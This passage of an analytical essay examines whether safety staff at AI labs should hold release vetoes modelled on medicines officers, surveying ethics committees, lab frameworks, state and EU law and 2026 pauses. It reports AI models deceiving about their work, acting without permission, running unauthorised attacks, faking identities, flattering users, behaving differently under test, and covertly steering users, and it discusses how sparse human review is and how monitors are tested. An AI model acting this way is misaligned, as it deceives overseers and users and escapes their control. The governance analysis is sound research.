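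| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |

These figures almost certainly overstate how much committees disagree about ordinary proposals. Gale and colleagues deliberately included contentious methods and refused to drop them, and only 27 of the 88 committees they approached agreed to take part. In the other two exercises, the committees couldn't question the researchers, whose answers might have settled some of the committees' doubts. A provisional verdict might also have later changed to either of the other two.

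The committees differed even more in their reasons. They raised 130 different themes about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. On average, those eight made up under a quarter of the themes a committee raised. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees had rejected the trial while others had only asked for changes. A researcher whose proposal fails for reasons that most other committees wouldn't have mentioned will probably blame bad luck, and a chief executive refused on similar grounds would have a decent argument for ignoring the decision.

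Committees can disagree without failing to protect people. The three committees that rejected the feeding trial objected to how parents would give consent, and their refusal would not have spared any baby an unusual treatment. Agreement wouldn't be strong evidence of protection either, because all the committees could overlook the same danger.

### Nobody has measured the protection

GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs had ever assessed how well the boards protect people. No validated measure of this exists, and an IRB's contribution is hard to separate from those of the sponsor, the institution and the researchers. If nobody is hurt in a trial, the IRB may have insisted on a safer dose, or the drug may have been harmless anyway.

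A study of oxygen levels in premature babies shows the difficulty. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites compared higher and lower levels, all within the accepted guidelines, to see which reduced the risk of an eye disease that can cause blindness. The babies given less oxygen had less eye disease but died significantly more often. In 2013 federal officials concluded that the lead university's IRB had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. They then paused their compliance action while they wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and they were still finalising it in January 2023. The trial also led paediatricians to change their guidelines, so an IRB that had refused it might have protected the babies in the study but harmed later ones.

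Experts have suggested giving IRBs mock proposals with known ethical problems, a fairer and less sensational version of the 2009 sting. GAO recommended in 2023 that the agencies examine this and other approaches. According to GAO, the agencies met with experts in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. The case for an IRB's veto therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on episodes such as two boards' rejection of the fake device.

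### Technology companies' advisory boards

Technology companies have set up ethics bodies that resemble IRBs but can't refuse anything. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, before it had met. The episode shows how easily a company can abolish a body that no law requires. It doesn't test the council's advice, because the council never had the chance to disagree with Google about a product.

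Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

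An IRB in the same position would only have had to withhold its approval. Axon's board members got a pause by resigning, which they could do only once and which left them with no say in what the company did next. Their resignations had an effect because the dispute was public and the product was alarming. Resigning over a quieter disagreement, such as how long to keep video footage, would probably not have changed the company's plans.

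Staff inside technology companies have described a similar lack of power. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed people responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The workers said they struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics used to judge teams, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. The interviews describe an earlier period of the industry and can't show how common these experiences were, or whether any product became more dangerous as a result. But they suggest that ethics workers without formal authority lose some of their colleagues' goodwill each time they object.

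### A committee or a named person

The studies of ethics committees compare committees with one another, not with a single officer. They help identify what a committee and an officer are each likely to get wrong, but they can't show which is better placed to refuse.

A committee makes refusal less frightening because its members share the blame. A Boeing manager who resented a refusal knew which engineer was responsible, but a university president angry about an IRB's refusal would have to blame at least five people, including one the university doesn't employ. A committee can also combine kinds of knowledge that no single officer has. For example, a surgeon may spot a dangerous incision, and a member with no medical training may notice that the consent form is incomprehensible.

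These advantages depend on members thinking for themselves. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, a review of research on committees that approve animal experiments, cites interviews in Sweden which indicated that hierarchies among members affected the meetings. A junior member may keep quiet once a professor has spoken. Each member may also assume that another has checked the facts, which could explain why a whole board at Coast accepted a claim that any member could have looked up.

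A committee can lose its advantage over a single officer if each member reads less carefully because the others are reading too. Suppose one careful officer has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous proposal. If five people each have the same chance, judge independently and decide by majority, the committee will recognise it 84% of the time. If less careful reading lowers each member's chance to 60%, the committee's chance drops to 68%, slightly worse than the one officer's. If all five rely on the same false summary, having five of them hardly helps.

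Letting any single member block a proposal would catch nearly every danger, but it would also block many safe proposals. If each member wrongly objects to 10% of safe proposals, a five-person committee with this rule would block 41% of them.

Committees are also slow. English research ethics committees meet once a month and review about six studies in four hours. In the trial that Gale and colleagues submitted, the median time from meeting to final decision was 14 working days, and the shortest was four. That is reasonable for a trial that will run for years, but a named officer can act the same day.

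It therefore seems best to divide the power between a named officer and a committee. The officer should be able to impose a hold alone and at once, and should be personally responsible for checking the evidence. The release should then stay blocked until the committee, which should include outsiders, decides to lift the hold. The officer would take less of the blame for a long delay, because the committee would have chosen to continue it. A mistaken hold would last only until the committee met, so the committee would have to be able to meet within days.

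The committee would still need a safeguard against inattentive members. Each member could write down a verdict and reasons before the discussion, which would make it harder to defer to the most senior person. Recording the verdicts by name would make members more careful, but managers could then resent individual members for their verdicts. One compromise is to give managers the committee's decision and reasons, and to show the individual verdicts only to an outside inspector.

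## What safety staff at AI labs can decide today

Federal rules give American institutional review boards the power to refuse research. At a frontier AI developer, the company's own safety framework mostly determines whether anyone can refuse a release. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ considerably, but at all five companies the people who run the tests mainly give advice.

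### OpenAI

OpenAI has one safety committee of employees and another of directors. The employees' committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations that the company's leadership may reject. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members. Of the five degrees of authority, the group has the power to advise and arguably the right to be consulted, because it reviews the test results before the decision.

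The directors' committee, called the Safety and Security Committee, is much more powerful. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on terms that included these:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
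- It can require safety measures and even halt a release, including the release of a model that has passed the company's own thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

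The chief executive can't lawfully override this power to stop, but safety staff don't hold it. A tester who thinks the chief executive has made a mistake still has to get the committee's attention, and under the framework the committee can ask for reports from the leadership whose decision is in dispute.

Another difficulty is that a board can fail to uphold a decision it has the legal power to make. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had complained of a lack of candour, not of a dangerous model, so this wasn't a test of a safety veto. Halting one release is a smaller step than removing a chief executive, and would probably be easier to sustain.

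### Anthropic

Anthropic comes closest to having a named officer like the QPPV. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report breaches anonymously. The chief executive and the officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to inform the board before going ahead. This arrangement seems to give the officer a power to sign off, but the policy didn't specify what would happen if the two disagreed, or limit the company's freedom to replace the officer.

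In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A manager would struggle to intimidate a co-founder, but a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer helps lead the research that the safety officer has to check. A German data protection officer with a comparable second job would probably have to give up one of the two roles.

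Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 around risk reports, in which it sets out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, a report lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high "even if it decides to proceed". This resembles a comply-or-explain duty, except that Anthropic imposes it on itself. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

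The Trust is a group of outsiders who control Anthropic's board. When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees were independent of management and investors and held no equity in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the authority to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and the right to regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, covers how to select reviewers and what access they get.

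These changes make the Trust better informed, but not every release needs its approval. Its strongest power is over who sits on the board. It could replace directors who ignored a danger, and the new directors could then overrule the chief executive, but this might take weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's stock market flotation to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. The shares began trading in November, so there has been little time to see whether this will happen.

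### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company may deploy a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable. In February 2025, the framework named the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, as one of these bodies. The framework leaves unclear whether Google's chief executive could reverse a refusal, and the council's members are insiders whom the company can replace.

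Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams assess a model with advice from reviewers in other disciplines. A leadership team then decides whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned in August 2025 to assign "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They would be responsible for reducing those risks, but the policy gave them no stated power to hold back a model.

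| Company | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Authority of safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, board | Advise |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Testers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, which the Trust controls | Testers advise, officer signs off |
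| Google DeepMind | Testers and researchers | Internal councils | Unstated | Testers advise, councils sign off |
| Meta | Research and product teams, reviewers | Leadership team | Unstated | Advise |
| xAI | Risk owners | Unstated | Unstated | Unclear |

All five companies employ their assessors and can dismiss them under ordinary employment law. None of these policies requires board approval to dismiss an assessor, whereas EU banking law requires it to dismiss a bank's head of risk.

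### Scoring twelve companies' frameworks

The gaps in the table are common across the industry. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

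The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without detailing it, and the other eight scored lower. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and that it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto.

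A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The median governance score was 20%, and this gap was the widest of any area in the study. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. If so, companies lack risk officers more because they choose not to appoint them than because doing so is difficult.

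The scores have limits. The researchers graded only what companies had written down, so a score may not reflect how effective a company's safety chief is or whether anyone follows the policy. They gave credit for making a commitment without judging how good it was, and they used criteria from a framework that SaferAI had itself helped to develop. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. These limits probably don't explain a median of zero, because a policy can name a risk officer in one sentence.

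### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance they use to carry it out. It doesn't require them to give any employee the power to refuse a release. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although the SaferAI researchers note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A company could be fined for ignoring a safety officer's veto that it had written into its framework, but not for leaving the veto out, which gives it a reason to promise less.

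The law does more to protect staff who speak up. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it applies to much the same people as the ones in the table's last column. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also:

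- run an anonymous internal reporting channel
- update the person who reported a concern every month
- pass reports on to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This makes it easier for the employee to deal with the question of motive. But the law protects disclosures about catastrophic dangers, which it defines roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who objects that a model lies to its users may not qualify. Google DeepMind is based in London, where many of its safety staff would have to rely on British whistleblowing law instead.

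California's attorney general can seek a fine but, unlike a medicines regulator, can't suspend a licence, because SB 53 doesn't create one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section like California's, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. If an audit's scope is wide enough, the auditor could compare what a safety team recommended with what the company did.

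The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It divides responsibility for the most serious risks among a board or committee that oversees, managers who own the risks, a senior executive who supports and monitors those managers, and an assurance function such as internal audit. The senior executive could be a chief risk officer but must not also run the core business that produces the risk, such as research or product development, so a chief science officer would be a poor fit.

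The code also requires companies to give risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias, and not to retaliate against workers who report concerns about such risks to the authorities. It gives the monitoring executive no veto. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine companies and require them to restrict or withdraw models in the EU. An AI safety officer at a company with European customers therefore has a regulator somewhat like the QPPV's, though its enforcement powers are very new.

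### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
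2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

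The accord lets the internal team check and report, but not block a release or make the company wait for its findings. The team can advise, which is one of the five degrees of authority. Its most useful new power is reporting to the board committee, which could keep management from softening its findings before they get there. But each company still decides who picks the team, sets its pay and can disband it. The team must also be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so it may have no firm standards to check against during that month.

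The effect of an internal safety team's report depends largely on the powers of the committee that receives it. At OpenAI, a board-level committee can already halt a release, so a blunt report might have serious consequences. A committee without that power could only press management to fix the problem.

The outside auditor's position is also vague. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and so would gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. The objection is a good one despite Desai's financial interest, since Boeing's certifying employees came under pressure even though they had rules on independence.

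The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that copied the commitments into its published framework might make them enforceable in California, where SB 53 sets fines for broken promises, but that step isn't part of the accord.

### Assessors inside the building

Some AI companies have let in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and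 publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded assessor can't stop a release either, but they can learn what the safety staff found and tell the public, which makes it riskier for managers to hide a bad result. They also don't depend on the company for promotion. The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates their power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's commitment voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic could presumably end it.

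### Who decided on the 2026 pauses

AI companies have stopped work for safety reasons several times in 2026. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

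OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best public evidence that findings by safety staff can stop a launch there. The decision was also expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI could have found a less expensive way to look responsible if that was all it wanted.

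But the decision was OpenAI's own, and its public explanation doesn't identify who made it or whether any executive argued for the launch. Under the April 2025 framework, the researchers could not have forced that decision. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release, but the chief executive could have released the model anyway unless the Safety and Security Committee stepped in. The framework also didn't clearly require the company to stop, because its main thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help with a biological attack, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it behaved.

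There is some reason to doubt that OpenAI holds every model to the same standard. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so the results don't prove that the company was inconsistent, but they show why outsiders would like to see its standard. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

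Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, is more visibly behind its pauses. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. No incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

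A delay before pretraining comes much earlier than a refusal to release, and it also prevents risks from internal use. The chief executive could also do things that no safety officer at these companies can, such as reassign staff from other teams. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

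It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety staff asked for the delay. The Responsible Scaling Officer might have been able to insist on one, because the 2025 policy required the officer to approve training decisions. Ordinary safety researchers could only have argued for one. The company will also judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is limited evidence, but it slightly weakens the usual argument that a pause would be too damaging for any company. The next pause may be harder to justify to investors because, as Amodei wrote, American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart.

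### Objections that failed

None of these pauses shows what happens when management disagrees with its safety staff. A few older disputes are better evidence. Most of them took place at OpenAI, whose internal arguments have been more public than its rivals'.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had told it before launch that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The formal tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI launched it. It withdrew the update within days, said that launching had been the wrong call, and promised to give such warnings more weight. The testers had only an impression, with no failed test to support it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable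 results. The testers also hadn't identified flattery as the problem, so the company's mistake was easier to make than it looks now.

The Washington Post reported that before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, safety staff felt pressed to fit their testing into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Whoever set the launch date limited how much the testers could find out, without having to overrule them.

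The same month, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team working on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, which the company then dissolved. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

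Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on that team, said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent some board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said he received a formal warning for it and later lost his job over an alleged leak. OpenAI said his concerns hadn't led to the dismissal. An outsider can't tell which account is right, as is usual after such a dismissal. Under SB 53, if an employee in this position first showed that a protected disclosure had contributed to the dismissal, the employer would now have to prove its case.

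At Anthropic the disputes are newer, and it is less clear that management overruled anyone on a particular release. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people there called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

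On a trial basis, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is automatic, so safety staff get two weeks to look for problems and nobody needs the courage to ask for it. If they find a problem late in that period and need more time, they will still have to persuade the company to extend the wait.

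## Which features would transfer to AI labs

No law gives an AI company's safety staff the power to hold back a model. The argument for borrowing one from medicines has four premises:

1. Safety staff see a model's dangers before anyone outside the company can.
2. Their employer may overrule them for commercial reasons.
3. Legal standing makes that less likely.
4. The features that work for medicines don't depend on anything peculiar to medicines.

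If all four are true, AI safety staff should get the same features. None is obviously true, and the last is only partly true.

### The argument for transfer

Safety staff may not be the first to notice a danger, because people now read very little of what AI systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, cites figures from Anthropic, whose automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week. People review about 50 of them.

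But the argument requires only that someone inside the company can see the danger before outsiders can, which is almost certainly true for a model that hasn't been released. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) mostly argues against letting AI developers control how business customers use their models, yet it concedes that a developer may see sudden jumps in ability that no customer could observe in time. The monitoring figures do change what an officer needs, because a right to read colleagues' reports is worth little if those colleagues haven't read the logs.

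Recent events make it harder to show that employers overrule their safety staff. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped a release and Anthropic delayed a training run, both at some cost. A chief executive who overrules a warning may also be right. For example, a model that finds security flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them, so delaying it can also do harm. But both companies chose to pause, and a rule for disputes has to work when a company would not. The premise is only that someone who gains from a launch shouldn't be the sole judge of whether it is safe, which can hold even if some overrides are right.

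The claim about legal standing is the weakest of the four. The risk posts and committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required at American banks mostly made no measurable difference to risk, and nobody has measured how much harm QPPVs or ethics committees prevent. The best reply is that Dodd-Frank didn't make any loan depend on the risk officer's consent, whereas a batch of medicine can't lawfully be sold until it is certified. Boeing's managers probably pressed inspectors because the inspectors' signatures mattered. A post created by statute probably does little by itself, but these cases support the narrower premise that legal standing reduces overrides when it is unlawful to go ahead without the officer's approval.

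Most of the features already exist outside medicines. European banks need their directors' approval to remove a head of risk, and Swedish bus drivers who serve as safety representatives can stop dangerous work. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of letting someone say no or check a decision, from quarantine to the jury, but they warn that these are "principles, not proof" and that each analogy fails somewhere when applied to frontier AI. That is a good reason not to copy the QPPV's job wholesale. Some features also depend on an outside authority that can act, or on a test with an agreed pass mark, both of which are scarce in AI.

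### How AI differs from medicines

A QPPV who loses an argument can turn to a regulator that can suspend the medicine's licence. AI models have no such licence, but governments have found other ways to stop them. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company withdraw or recall a model, but it describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice".

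The American government has restricted access to an AI model without a statute written for that purpose. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards for public use, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and disabled access to the most powerful version. The government can therefore stop a model, but an American safety officer has no defined way to ask it to do so, and no public rules set out what evidence would be enough. An order would also come too late once a developer had published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy could keep using it.

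The lack of settled pass marks is a harder problem. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no agreed evaluation methods even for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Unlike drugs, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A failed test is therefore much better evidence than a passed one. Failure should block a release automatically, but the officer should still be able to object when a model passes.

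Unlike a medicine in a warehouse, a model can do harm as soon as its developer starts using it. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues trace that year's loss-of-control incidents to models in internal use. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns, so a veto that applied only to public releases would have had nothing to block while the model was withheld. The closest equivalent to internal use in medicine is a clinical trial, which needs an ethics committee's approval. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

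AI companies also work much faster than the drug industry, where regulators take months to assess a new medicine. OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June 2026 at the government's request, and by 8 July the government had cleared it for a broad launch. A committee that meets monthly could miss a dispute over such a launch entirely. Someone also has to decide what happens if a review isn't finished on time. In OpenAI's proposed framework, a government evaluator would test each model before release but couldn't block it, and the company could launch if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then delay launches without preventing any.

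Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about what they call review debt, where a company starts on its next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last. They don't claim that checking should be faster than building.

An officer would also have very few potential employers. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so an officer known for blocking launches at one could apply to only about four others, all under the same competitive pressure. Small drug companies can share an outside QPPV, but rival AI labs would be reluctant to show their unreleased models to the same person. The small number of labs does help regulators, who could station an examiner at every one, which no medicines agency could do with drug companies.

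Finally, the officer would have to rely on AI to do much of the checking, because nobody can read and think about a week of records from 30,000 agents the way a QPPV can with three reports of liver damage. The AI monitors that choose which records people see may share the agents' blind spots. People also tend to go along with AI advice. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of participants' choices matched the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

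A serious incident would make this worse. If it produced 5,000 flags, reviewers reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks. They could surely go faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough. An officer's signature might then mean only that the monitors had raised no flags.

Airport security offers a partial remedy. American screeners sometimes see fake images of weapons on their live X-ray screens, which lets the authorities measure how many the screeners miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults in AI agents' work in the same way and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun testing their monitors like this, but nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers.

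### Feature by feature

Liability appears twice in the table because punishing an officer for hiding a danger is very different from punishing one for misjudging it.

| Feature | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | As it is | Someone has to connect scattered warnings, whatever the product |
| Information rights | If changed | The officer needs original logs and access to internal models, because AI-written summaries may leave out the danger |
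| Audit trigger | If changed | Audits should plant faults to test the monitors and reviewers, as well as check procedures |
| Written-answer duty | As it is | It needs neither a pass mark nor a regulator |
| Veto | If changed | It should be automatic after a failed test, temporary for other dangers, and cover internal use |
| Dismissal protection | If changed | With so few employers, an officer needs some pay after leaving as well as a fair hearing |
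| Board line | As it is | Directors can hear about a dangerous model as easily as about a bad loan |
| Liability for hiding a danger | As it is | A court can judge honesty without an agreed safety test |
| Liability for a harmful release | Does not transfer | Without agreed tests, a court can't easily tell carelessness from bad luck |
| Regulator contact | If changed | American law would have to name a regulator and say what it must do with a warning |

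The one feature that would otherwise not transfer could work if the officer releases a model that failed a test the company chose in advance, because a court would then have a standard to judge the officer against. The officer's position would be close to that of Thomas Haider at MoneyGram, who had the spreadsheets and the authority to act.

AI labs already have some formal contact with regulators. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that allow evaluations before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. These agreements connect the government with the company, but don't give a safety officer who disagrees with the company a separate way to reach regulators. It is also uncertain who in the US government would respond to such an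 officer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews new models, during which officials reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports. Officers in Europe would have a clearer point of contact, since the Commission's AI Office is responsible for oversight and has the powers to carry it out.

### An outside supervisor

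Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that anyone on the company's payroll can be independent enough. Their alternative is a team inside each lab with the same access as employees, paid from a fund to which all participating labs contribute. The team would take a concern to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. One person would hold the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

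- starting a training run above a set size
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment.

The lab couldn't dismiss a safety officer it didn't employ, and the officer wouldn't report to the chief executive. This would guard against pressure through pay or the threat of dismissal better than any employee protection could.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's weak points. At first only a contract would bind the lab, and a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. The power to stop training and releases would begin only after a set number of labs had signed, so that the first to join wouldn't fall behind. And an outsider with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the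 bank collapsed in 2023.

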